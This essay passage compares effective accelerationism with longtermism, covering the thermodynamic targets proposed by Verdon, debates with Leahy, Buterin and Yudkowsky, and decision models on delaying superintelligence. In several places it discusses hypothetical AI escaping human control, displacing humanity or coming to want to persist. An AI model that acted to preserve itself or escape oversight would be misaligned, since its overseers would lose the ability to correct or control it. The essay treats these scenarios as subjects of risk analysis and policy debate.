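The third row describes a civilisation with technology far beyond any known today, which wastes no matter and gives off its heat at the lowest temperature that space now allows. The smaller black hole still yields more than 400 million times as much entropy. Growing bacteria would yield more than a black hole only if the hole weighed less than about seven billion kilograms, which would make it smaller than a proton. Anyone who wanted as much entropy as possible should therefore throw everything, including the civilisation, into the largest black hole within reach. Verdon doesn't want this. He told Fridman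 that he would join a mission to a black hole to orbit it "and obviously not fall into it".

Matter doesn't fall quickly into black holes either. The black hole at the centre of our galaxy has a mass of about four million suns, while the galaxy has more than a hundred billion stars. Nearly all of them have stayed out of the hole for billions of years because they move sideways fast enough to miss it. Their falling in would produce a huge gain in entropy, but that gain doesn't pull them in. How much entropy a change would produce is therefore a poor guide to whether it will happen, which counts against a forecast of black holes as much as against a forecast of civilisations.

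The post's writer compares ranking civilisations by entropy to judging a chef's meal by the excrement it becomes. The alternative is a "thermodynamic GDP", which would count the number and complexity of the transactions that extract useful work from a flow of energy. This measure would at least distinguish a forest from soot. But a reader's example in the comments, though meant to make a different point, shows a weakness in it. People sitting in a circle take paperclips apart, remake them and pass them on, carrying out a great many transactions but producing nothing anyone wants.

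### Connor Leahy and the false vacuum

Verdon disowned entropy as a goal in February 2024, during a debate with Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture. Leahy began by asking whether there were any technologies that people should ban, and Verdon eventually accepted that there might be. Leahy then brought up a device that could collapse the false vacuum. Some physicists suspect that empty space isn't in its lowest possible energy state. If a large enough bubble of the lower state formed, it would spread at almost the speed of light, release an enormous amount of energy and destroy everything in its path.

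About an hour and a half into their conversation, Verdon said that e/acc is about maximising free energy, not entropy. Leahy asked whether e/accs should then want to collapse the false vacuum.

This objection is fair to Verdon because he had said that his view rests on physics, and the exponential in Crooks's relation applies even to outcomes that a reasonable person would reject. If releasing more heat made a future worth having, the collapse of the vacuum would be an excellent future. The same objection would be unfair to most people, because those who say they value something rarely mean that they value nothing else. Someone who praises economic growth, for example, doesn't have to approve of selling nerve gas.

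Verdon has a good answer if his goal is to capture free energy, not merely to release it. After the collapse, nobody would be left to use the energy, so civilisation would capture none. Leahy's example therefore refutes a goal of dissipation but not a goal of capture. However, this answer relies on the idea that capture requires someone who survives to use the energy, and Crooks's relation doesn't include any such person.

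Taken literally, "maximising free energy" would mean doing as little as possible, because a region cut off from its surroundings can only lose free energy over time. Sandberg's sleeping aliens would come closer to this than a civilisation building a Dyson swarm.

### New versions of the claim, 2026

In March 2026 Verdon debated Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who favours accelerating technology more selectively. According to its chapter list, a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) covers thermodynamics, entropy and civilisation for about twenty of its 98 minutes before reaching the two men's "core disagreement". A central topic was whether anyone can steer acceleration. A strong version of the claim that physics favours expanding civilisations would rule that out, because acceleration could go in only one direction.

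Four months later, Verdon told Hsu that the "generalized second law of thermodynamics" ties progress to the arrow of time. Physicists usually use that name for a rule Jacob Bekenstein proposed in the 1970s, that the total entropy of black holes and everything outside them never decreases. That law covers the whole universe, but under it, throwing a civilisation into a black hole produces a large gain in entropy. Verdon may instead have meant England's extension of the second law to driven systems, which allows progress but doesn't guarantee it.

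He also appealed to the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose theory holds that living things survive by predicting their surroundings and avoiding surprises, and said that he was preparing papers with people from Friston's group. Friston's central quantity is also called free energy, but it comes from statistics:

F = −ln p(o) + D.

Here p(o) is the probability that an organism's internal model assigns to its observation, so the first term is large when the observation is surprising. D measures how far the organism's beliefs are from the best conclusion it could have drawn. F is a pure number, not an amount of energy, and in Friston's theory organisms try to make it small. Verdon told Hsu that better prediction goes together with capturing more thermodynamic free energy. It often does. For example, a fox that predicts where rabbits will be eats better.

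But Friston's theory doesn't always favour expansion. His critics point out that an animal could avoid surprises by sitting in a dark, empty room. He replies that animals expect food and company, so an empty room would soon surprise them. This reply saves the theory by making an animal's behaviour depend on what it expects. A species that expected to live quietly on one planet could therefore minimise surprise by staying there.

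### Four candidates for a target

Verdon told Hsu that free-energy capture is a measure of progress that can be "derived from the equations of physics", and that valuing intelligence and knowledge follows from it. Including entropy, which he mentioned to Fridman, e/acc has had at least four possible targets, and they favour different futures.

| Target | What it would favour most | What physics supplies |
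|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Feeding matter to black holes | A total that never falls, with no preferred speed or route |
| Free energy captured | Collecting matter and taking stars apart | A quantity that depends on the surroundings |
| Kardashev level | Using energy quickly | A unit of power |
| Intelligence | More and better thinking, on as little energy as possible | A minimum cost for erasing information |

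A Dyson swarm captures only starlight, and very little of a star's mass ever becomes light. A civilisation that wanted to capture the most free energy would do better to dismantle the star, if it knew how to convert matter into energy.

The amount of free energy available from matter also depends on its surroundings. A lake at 20 °C can do no work in surroundings at 20 °C, but it could drive an engine beside a glacier. For practical purposes, the amount depends on knowledge too. Nobody could use the energy in uranium before scientists discovered fission in 1938. We can calculate free energy exactly once we have chosen a system, its surroundings and the processes we allow, but these choices don't follow from the equations.

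The Kardashev scale measures how fast a civilisation uses energy. A civilisation that uses 10¹⁵ watts for a thousand years consumes as much energy as one that uses 10¹⁸ watts for a single year, but only the second reaches Type I. Verdon described Type I to Fridman as producing as much power as all the sunlight that reaches Earth. If people did this on the ground with nuclear fusion, the added heat would raise the planet's average surface temperature from about 15 °C to about 86 °C, even if nothing else about the atmosphere changed. Verdon doesn't have to recommend that, since he told Hsu that much of our computing could move to a swarm around the Sun, but the overheated planet would still count as Type I.

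Intelligence is the most attractive of the four, and the furthest from anything that physicists measure. Speaking to Hsu, Verdon guessed that Anthropic's Mythos model might need about a megawatt, 50,000 times as much power as a human brain, but he thought that the cleverest people were still ahead of it in many respects. If so, power is a very poor guide to intelligence. Landauer's limit is no better, since the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is the same whether the bit belongs to a proof or to random noise.

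He also proposed a simple model of discovery, in which many intelligent minds work in parallel and each has flashes of insight at random. With n minds that each have λ insights a year, the expected number after t years is

n × λ × t.

Doubling the number of minds would then double the number of insights, but it would double the number of discoveries only if the minds had different ideas. A million copies of one AI might keep rediscovering the same thing. The model therefore supports his case for variety better than his case for scale. It also assumes that there is something worth discovering, which is reasonable but doesn't follow from thermodynamics.

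Verdon's own most distant hopes also involve black holes. He told Fridman that a civilisation beyond Type III might be able to engineer them to create new universes and pass information on to them, leaving a legacy after our own universe has run down. He presented this as a possibility that we would have to climb the scale to investigate. Someone who mainly wanted to increase entropy would see no reason to pass on the information.

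### One winner or many

In July 2026 an OpenAI researcher who posts under the name roon objected that a single replicator might take nearly everything. Even if e/acc is right about the physics, and the universe does fill up with things that capture energy and copy themselves, we still don't know how many kinds of thing there would be.

Verdon described life to Hsu as a big Petri dish in which genes, ideas and cultures compete for territory. In a real dish with one food supply, the fastest-growing strain can crowd out the others. Similarly, Bostrom's unconscious modules could end up with nearly all the stars by growing only slightly faster than their conscious rivals.

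There are reasons to expect more variety than this. Earth has millions of species because it offers many different ways to survive, and a newcomer rarely excels at all of them. Distance would help too. Because nothing travels faster than light, a replicator that set out early in one direction could keep its lead there over a slightly faster rival that started elsewhere. But starlight is much the same everywhere, which leaves less room for specialists than a rainforest does. Which of these effects would be stronger depends on technology and geography, which the second law doesn't determine.

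One replicator could capture as much free energy as a million. The physics also doesn't require the most successful replicator to resemble us. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* illustrates this with a machine that mindlessly turns everything into paperclips and might be a better replicator than any human descendant.

Verdon shares part of the worry. He told Hsu that the greatest danger is a large gap in AI capabilities, because whoever was far ahead could predict everyone else's behaviour and dominate them. He wants people to spread those capabilities as evenly as possible because he thinks domination leads to oppression and war. These are good reasons, but they concern what happens to people living under the winner, which a count of captured energy leaves out.

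## How each view leads to an attitude toward AI risk, 2023–2026

If a mindless paperclip machine took over the galaxy, longtermists would call it a catastrophe, while someone who cared only about capturing energy might call it a success. But this difference in values explains only part of the disagreement about AI. People with the same values can also disagree if they expect different things to happen, so we have to separate what each camp wants from what it thinks is likely.

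### How likely is a catastrophe?

When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him, reporters described the episode as a fight between effective altruists and accelerationists. Shortly afterwards, in December 2023, Torres argued in Truthdig that the camps differ most over how likely an existential catastrophe is to result from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking. Verdon put the probability at "zero or near zero". Many longtermists thought it was high enough that governments should slow work on more powerful AI until safety research caught up.

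Torres thought the two visions of the future were almost the same. On an imagined map of ideologies five feet square, Torres put the camps an inch apart and both about three feet from AI ethics, which studies harms that AI already causes, such as bias and the exploitation of workers. Both camps want a growing population and would accept non-biological descendants. Both also fear stagnation, which Verdon called "far more dangerous than growth" and MacAskill has warned could make extinction or a permanent collapse more likely.

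The best evidence for this diagnosis comes from people who are enthusiastic about nearly every technology except AGI. Torres quotes someone who asked on Twitter whether there was an e/acc for everything but nuclear weapons, bioweapons and a few other dangers. Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the term for that was "doomer". Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman at OpenAI, said he was a doomer who was also "basically e/acc" about everything except building human-level AI. Shear and Verdon could want the same future and still disagree about human-level AI, because Shear thinks it might kill everyone.

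Torres also observed that most accelerationists would oppose regulation even if the danger were real, because they expect free markets to handle it better than governments. So the camps disagree about both the size of the risk and how to reduce it.

### Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz on what Verdon wants

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for two decades that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. When people proposed in late 2023 that he debate Verdon, he replied that he wasn't sure what the two would debate, because they didn't seem to disagree about which actions would cause which outcomes. In Mowshowitz's summary, Yudkowsky calls the outcome terrible, whereas Verdon calls it "Good". Mowshowitz agreed with Yudkowsky and said he would value nothing in the universe Verdon hoped for.

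If they were right, no discovery about AI could settle the matter. But some of Mowshowitz's readers thought he had misread Verdon. They quoted the *Notes*, in which the founders of e/acc hope to spread consciousness and expect unconscious "zombie" intelligences to lose out. On this reading, Verdon and Yudkowsky would both be horrified by a galaxy of machines that felt nothing, but they disagree about how likely it is. Another reader argued against e/acc that if the first AGI will probably not be conscious, people who want to preserve consciousness shouldn't hurry to build it.

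According to a passage quoted in the same discussion, an accelerationist whose disagreement was purely factual would predict, "as an empirical fact about the universe", that AIs of almost any design will care about other sentient minds, and would promise to back off if shown that this was false. One commenter said he believed roughly this, with some caveats. He rejected the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Another suggested that competition might eliminate AIs with fixed ultimate goals. He was told that an AI that competently pursues a harmful aim is dangerous whether or not the aim is ultimate. The *Notes* make a prediction of this kind about consciousness, but don't say what e/accs should do if it turns out to be wrong.

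Some of the disagreement is about values and would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose that conscious, happy machines replaced humanity. The founders of e/acc have no particular allegiance to biology, and a strict total utilitarian wouldn't object in principle either, provided that the machines' welfare made up for what humans lost. Mowshowitz would object, because he wants people to survive. In 2026 Hsu put a similar objection to Verdon, on behalf of people who think nothing could make up for the loss of humans. Verdon said he understood the feeling, since evolution favours creatures that want their genes to last, but his advice to them was to "take yourself out of being in the game". This disagreement puts Verdon and the strict utilitarians on one side and Mowshowitz and most of the public on the other, so it doesn't divide e/acc from longtermism.

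### Launching now or in twenty years

An example with invented numbers separates the effect of values from that of beliefs. Suppose we can launch a superintelligence now or first spend twenty years on safety research, which would cut every risk by a fifth. A welfarist counts only the good future as a success. A pure energy maximiser also counts the future in which an unfeeling AI displaces us, because the AI would capture just as much energy.

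| | Launch now | Launch in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Good future | 90% | 92% |
| AI displaces humanity and expands without welfare | 9% | 7.2% |
| Expansion ends for good | 1% | 0.8% |
| Chance of success for the welfarist | 90% | 92% |
| Chance of success for the energy maximiser | 99% | 99.2% |

If the future lasts a billion years, a twenty-year delay loses about 2 parts in 100 million of it. By waiting, the welfarist gains two percentage points, about a million times that loss, and the maximiser gains a fifth of a point, about 100,000 times the loss. Both should therefore wait, as Bostrom's 2003 rule on delay would suggest, and the thermodynamic goal alone gives no reason to hurry.

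Waiting might carry a danger of its own, however. Let s be the chance that a twenty-year delay turns into permanent stagnation. Each of them is indifferent between launching and waiting when

(1 − s) × 0.92 = 0.90 for the welfarist, and (1 − s) × 0.992 = 0.99 for the maximiser.

The solutions are about 2.2 per cent and 0.2 per cent. If both put the risk of stagnation at 1 per cent, the maximiser should launch now and the welfarist should wait, although they agree on every fact. Values therefore affect the decision, but only within a range that depends on how dangerous waiting is.

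Beliefs about AI consciousness can narrow or eliminate that range. If the AI that displaced us would have good lives of its own, the welfarist should use the maximiser's figures. If there were an even chance of that, the welfarist's limit would fall from 2.2 to about 1.15 per cent.

The example also shows that Verdon's estimate of the risk as "near zero" does little to justify hurrying. Suppose the total risk of disaster is only one in a thousand, and waiting still cuts it by a fifth. The gain from waiting is then 10,000 times the loss from delay. On these assumptions, waiting loses more than it gains only if the total risk is below one in ten million, so "near zero" would have to mean a risk that low. Someone who puts the risk any higher and still wants to hurry must think that waiting is dangerous, or care especially about people who can't wait.

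The maximiser would prefer the riskier launch only if the unfeeling AI would capture over 11 per cent more energy than our descendants, because safety research would then make the higher-energy outcome less likely. But the maximiser could do better still by spending the twenty years building such an AI on purpose.

### Why e/accs think waiting is dangerous

E/accs favor speed because they combine their goal with beliefs about AI and politics, most of which have little to do with physics. One such belief is that nobody can meaningfully quantify the risk. Verdon, quoted in Truthdig, dismissed accounts of AI doom as "fictitious stories" that fail when examined from first principles. In July 2026 he told Hsu that worried people imagine AIs as greedy, suspicious humans. He said present systems have little or no interest in their own survival, since they start up, read some notes, do a bit of work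 and shut down again.

He allowed that this might change. But if machines came to want to persist, he thought that humans who talked of bombing data centres would provoke the war they feared. He called this "hyperstition", meaning that a belief about the future helps to bring it about. His other example was people so worried about pandemics that they study dangerous viruses, one of which then escapes from a laboratory. This is a sensible warning about some kinds of safety research, but in giving it he admits that people can cause a catastrophe by accident, which is hard to reconcile with a near-zero probability of one.

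If the risk can't be estimated, a figure near zero is no better supported than one of 10 per cent. Uncertainty also doesn't make a risk small. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that AI is harmless, but gives a 10 per cent chance to the view that it has a 50 per cent chance of killing us. They should act as if the risk were 5 per cent.

In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, Buterin said that much depends on which part of history we compare AI with. The record is reassuring if AI is another invention like the printing press, but bad if it is more like a new species that is cleverer than the existing ones. Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome at 8 or 9 per cent. Wiblin, whose estimate was similar, called this almost the most inconvenient number possible. He would speed up AI development if the risk were one in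 a thousand and thought it would be crazy to continue at one in two, but between 1 and 10 per cent he found it really unclear whether the benefits were worth the risk.

### Can competition keep AI safe?

E/accs also trust competition to control any dangerous AI. Torres describes the idea as having a thousand good AGIs to counteract a bad one, and compares it to the National Rifle Association's argument about good guys with guns. Verdon partly accepts the comparison. He told Hsu and his colleagues that Americans need an equivalent of the Second Amendment for computing power, so that no government or company can have overwhelmingly better AI than everyone else. He wants people to own a personal AI that keeps learning and that only they control.

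Whether rivals can stay roughly equal depends on how AI improves. As Buterin explained in the 80,000 Hours interview, exponential growth preserves the ratios between competitors, but faster growth widens them. Suppose one company's AI starts 10 per cent ahead, with a capability of 1.1 against its rival's 1. If each grows in proportion to its capability,

dx/dt = x,

the leader stays 10 per cent ahead for ever. If a more capable AI is also better at improving itself, growth might follow

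dx/dt = x²

instead. By time 0.9, the leader has reached 110 and its rival only 10, so a lead of 10 per cent has become an elevenfold one. Buterin's worst case is a sudden breakthrough that lets whoever finds it make all the other discoveries before anyone else. Nobody knows which pattern AI will follow, and the case for relying on competition is much weaker in the last two.

Even a stable balance helps only if defenders can keep up with attackers. Verdon thinks they can, because better AI can protect computer networks and human health as well as attack them. This is plausible for software, which people can repair in hours, but less plausible for an engineered disease, because making and delivering vaccines would take time even with many AIs working on defense.

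### The fear of a world government

For many e/accs, the greatest danger in slowing down is political. In the July interview, Hsu argued, and Verdon agreed, that if every country but Singapore stopped building powerful AI, Singapore would win, so a ban would have to cover the whole world. That would require a world government to watch "every ounce of compute", as Verdon put it, and whoever ran that government could control everyone else. Verdon said he would rather die than let officials use a single powerful AI that understood the public well enough to manufacture consent for anything, leaving democracy as an illusion.

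Longtermists have good reason to share this fear, because a permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe by their own definition. In the worked example, a 2.2 per cent chance that waiting leads to one would cancel the whole benefit of waiting. But they can dispute whether slowing down makes tyranny more likely than racing does. A race can also end with one winner, as it might under Buterin's faster kinds of growth. And limiting only the few largest training projects would need much less policing than banning every basement computer, although it would also prevent less.

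In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin argued that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that pursuing profit won't by itself lead to the best direction. He wanted people to favour technologies that protect against harm from others, an approach he calls d/acc (defensive acceleration). Wiblin observed in the 80,000 Hours interview that both Andreessen and a Twitter account devoted to the danger of extinction had praised the essay. Buterin thought this was partly because he had taken the fear of a totalitarian world government as seriously as the fear that AI will kill everyone. His explanation supports Torres's view that the camps differ largely in what they expect, since he won support from people in both without asking either to change its ideals.

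### Welfarists who are in a hurry

Some longtermists have found reasons of their own to worry about waiting. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, compared the one-off danger of launching a superintelligence with the danger from everything else that builds up while we wait. The best time to launch is when

proportional yearly gain in the chance of a safe launch = yearly risk from everything else.

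In the earlier example, the chance rises from 90 to 92 per cent over twenty years, a proportional gain of about 0.11 per cent a year. If other threats, such as pandemics and nuclear war, carried a 10 per cent chance of permanent disaster per century, the chance over twenty years would be about 2.1 per cent, close to the welfarist's limit of 2.2 per cent. Launching and waiting would then be almost equally good, assuming that a successful launch would end those other threats. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

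Leopold Aschenbrenner made a related argument about economic growth in 2020, which Bostrom summarises. Humanity may already be able to build weapons that could destroy it but still be too poor to pay for much protection. Faster growth could then improve our long-term chances by shortening this dangerous phase, even if it raised the risk in the meantime. E/accs say something similar about stagnation, but Aschenbrenner favours faster growth because it could help humanity survive.

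Another argument against slowing AI is that AI could save people who are already alive. Andreessen wrote in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that slowing AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and called preventing such an AI "a form of murder". His argument appeals to welfare, as does Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, which makes a far more careful case from a person-affecting view.

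Bostrom rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. He prefers to compare it with risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people die every day. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching immediately, rather than never, raises life expectancy if

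(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance of failure. The condition holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. Even if superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, a risk of up to a third would be worth taking.

Developers could delay advanced AI instead of launching it now or never, so Bostrom also calculated how long to wait while safety improves. These are some of his results without discounting.

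| Yearly cut in the risk from safety work | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |

Waiting for safety to improve is often of little use if progress is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. The eight months come from weighing the risk that research removes against the deaths that occur during the wait. If the risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth a year, a year of research lowers it by 2 percentage points. But in the model 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived the launch, so waiting also loses 2 per cent of people who would otherwise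 have lived.

That 2.5 per cent is too high for the near future. Bostrom derives it from a constant death rate that gives people an average of 40 more years to live. But 170,000 deaths a day come to only about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year, because most people alive now will die decades from now. Using 0.8 per cent in the model changes the eight-month wait to roughly ten years. A person-affecting view still supports much shorter delays than Bostrom's 2003 argument allowed, but longer ones than his table suggests.

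Based on his more detailed models, he recommends reaching AGI quickly and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before releasing it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause comes late because safety researchers would learn most once they could study the finished system. Giving priority to the old, the sick and the poor shortens the wait, since they have most to gain from an early launch. A breakthrough against ageing would lengthen it. If age-related decline were about to drop by 90 per cent, for example, launching in fifty years could make sense, because fewer people would die in that time than now die in ten years. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

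*Full speed ahead*, by Häggström, counts Bostrom's new paper as an argument for accelerationism, a position Häggström finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Others asked why Bostrom had changed his emphasis, since his book *Superintelligence* had argued that reducing existential risk was our main moral priority from an impersonal point of view. The new paper doesn't withdraw that argument. Bostrom says that he has left out future generations and that an analysis including them might never get done. In an online discussion of the paper, he replied that voters and governments also give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. That makes the paper relevant to politics, but it doesn't show that leaving those people out is right.

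Bostrom's two arguments use the same kind of arithmetic, but one can justify a delay of millions of years, while the other often supports a delay of only months. They differ mainly in whether they count people who don't yet exist, a question of values on which welfarists disagree.

### Does faster progress bring the end closer?

Someone who does count future generations might still want progress to come sooner, so that people enjoy its benefits for longer. Ord has shown that this depends on what eventually ends humanity's story. Suppose life today is worth 1 unit a year and will have improved to 1,000 units a year by the time humanity dies out. If we advance all progress by one year, we skip a year at today's level. If the date of the end stays fixed, we gain an extra year at the highest level, so the net gain is

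1,000 − 1 = 999 units.

But if the end also comes a year earlier, we gain no extra year, and the result is a loss of 1 unit.

Developing technology faster would not change when civilisation ends if the cause is outside our control, such as the death of the stars, but it would probably bring the end forward if the cause is a technology we invent. Bostrom assumed in 2003 that delay shortens the future, which is true only in the first case. The amount of energy civilisation captures also depends on when it ends, so e/acc supporters need to address this too. Verdon's example of an asteroid is the most favourable case for him, because progress could prevent the impact and postpone the end, while a weapon invented along the way is the least favourable.

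Ord concludes that we know too little about how humanity will end to be confident that general progress is worth advancing. He suggests trying to advance some kinds of progress relative to others, which Buterin also wants.

### The argument over a pause in 2026

In March 2026, Verdon and Buterin spent about eight minutes of their a16z crypto debate on whether to slow AI down. According to Coinlive, Buterin said that he was not opposed to AGI but thought it would be safer if it arrived in eight years than in four. He said a four-year delay would be worthwhile but a 400-year delay would be unacceptable. He also doubted whether humanity could choose the slower path.

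His limits make sense for someone who cares about people now alive or fears stagnation. They don't follow from counting future lives, because even 400 years is only 0.4 millionths of a billion years. An impersonal longtermist would accept that delay to reduce the risk of catastrophe by one in a million, provided the delay created no dangers of its own.

In July, Verdon argued against a pause. John Greer, who is making a documentary about AI with Hsu, asked him whether he would want China to stop too if the United States did. Verdon replied that even if the two countries made a deal, "secretly they wouldn't pause", because there was too much to gain. Binder's model lends this some support, since it implies that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even bigger risks than humanity as a whole should. But countries can have strong reasons to cheat and still be unable to hide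 it. Verdon didn't discuss whether inspectors could find a secret project in time, which would partly determine whether a pause held.

He also rejected any comparison with nuclear weapons, arguing that they are purely destructive while intelligence creates order. AI's usefulness does mean that a pause would give up more benefits, but it doesn't make AI less dangerous. He was less absolute about regulation than his reputation suggests. He thought some might be acceptable eventually, but that for now "no regulation is best until we figure out" how the technology works. Longtermists agree that the technology is poorly understood, but for that reason they would rather find out how it works before making it more powerful.

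In the same interview, Verdon praised Elon Musk for making plans for SpaceX that were close to pure e/acc. Two months later, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the leading AI companies to slow down. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, reports that Altman and Musk quickly endorsed the call, while the White House resisted it. Musk's plans for solar collectors in space are compatible with backing a slowdown, since someone who wants a civilisation to use the Sun's whole output has good reason to want it to survive long enough to do so.

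Verdon and Buterin agree more about who should control AI than about how fast it should develop. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* reported on an essay in which Buterin criticised a plan for one supposedly safe company to build a decisive lead. He wanted open access to models, widely distributed defences and international oversight. Verdon would welcome the first two but distrusts international control, for much the same reason that Buterin distrusts control by one company.

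### Is the risk still "near zero"?

Verdon's estimate from 2023 is hard to reconcile with what he said in 2026. He told Hsu that Anthropic was obsessed with building a single dominant AI and seemed to be "on the edge of creating it". He also warned that competition between such AIs could lead to major wars, or to the totalitarian future that he would rather die than see. He expects humans to misuse AI, whereas Yudkowsky expects AI to escape human control. But a permanent tyranny maintained by AI would also be an existential catastrophe from AI, and Verdon evidently doesn't consider that possibility remote.

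He may never have meant the figure literally. Explaining his online character to Greer, he said that whatever his real opinions about safety and speed, he had decided to "take the antipodal point" to the prevailing view to create a new one. That is a reasonable way to start an argument, but it means his public estimates are weak evidence of what he believes and even weaker evidence of the actual risk.

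Insiders' statements in 2026 also count against Verdon. Goertzel, who thinks Yudkowsky's prediction of certain doom is extremely wrong, describes a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and left the industry that summer or early autumn. The researcher said that the people building these systems privately believe the systems could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Verdon suspects some of those who call for safety of seeking power, and their opinions are not measurements. But several executives who compete with one another asked to slow down, which is significant because they have much to lose by doing so. Their worry doesn't establish that the risk is 10 per cent, or even 1 per cent, but it makes it very hard to be confident that the risk is below one in ten million, as the case for haste would require if waiting were otherwise safe.
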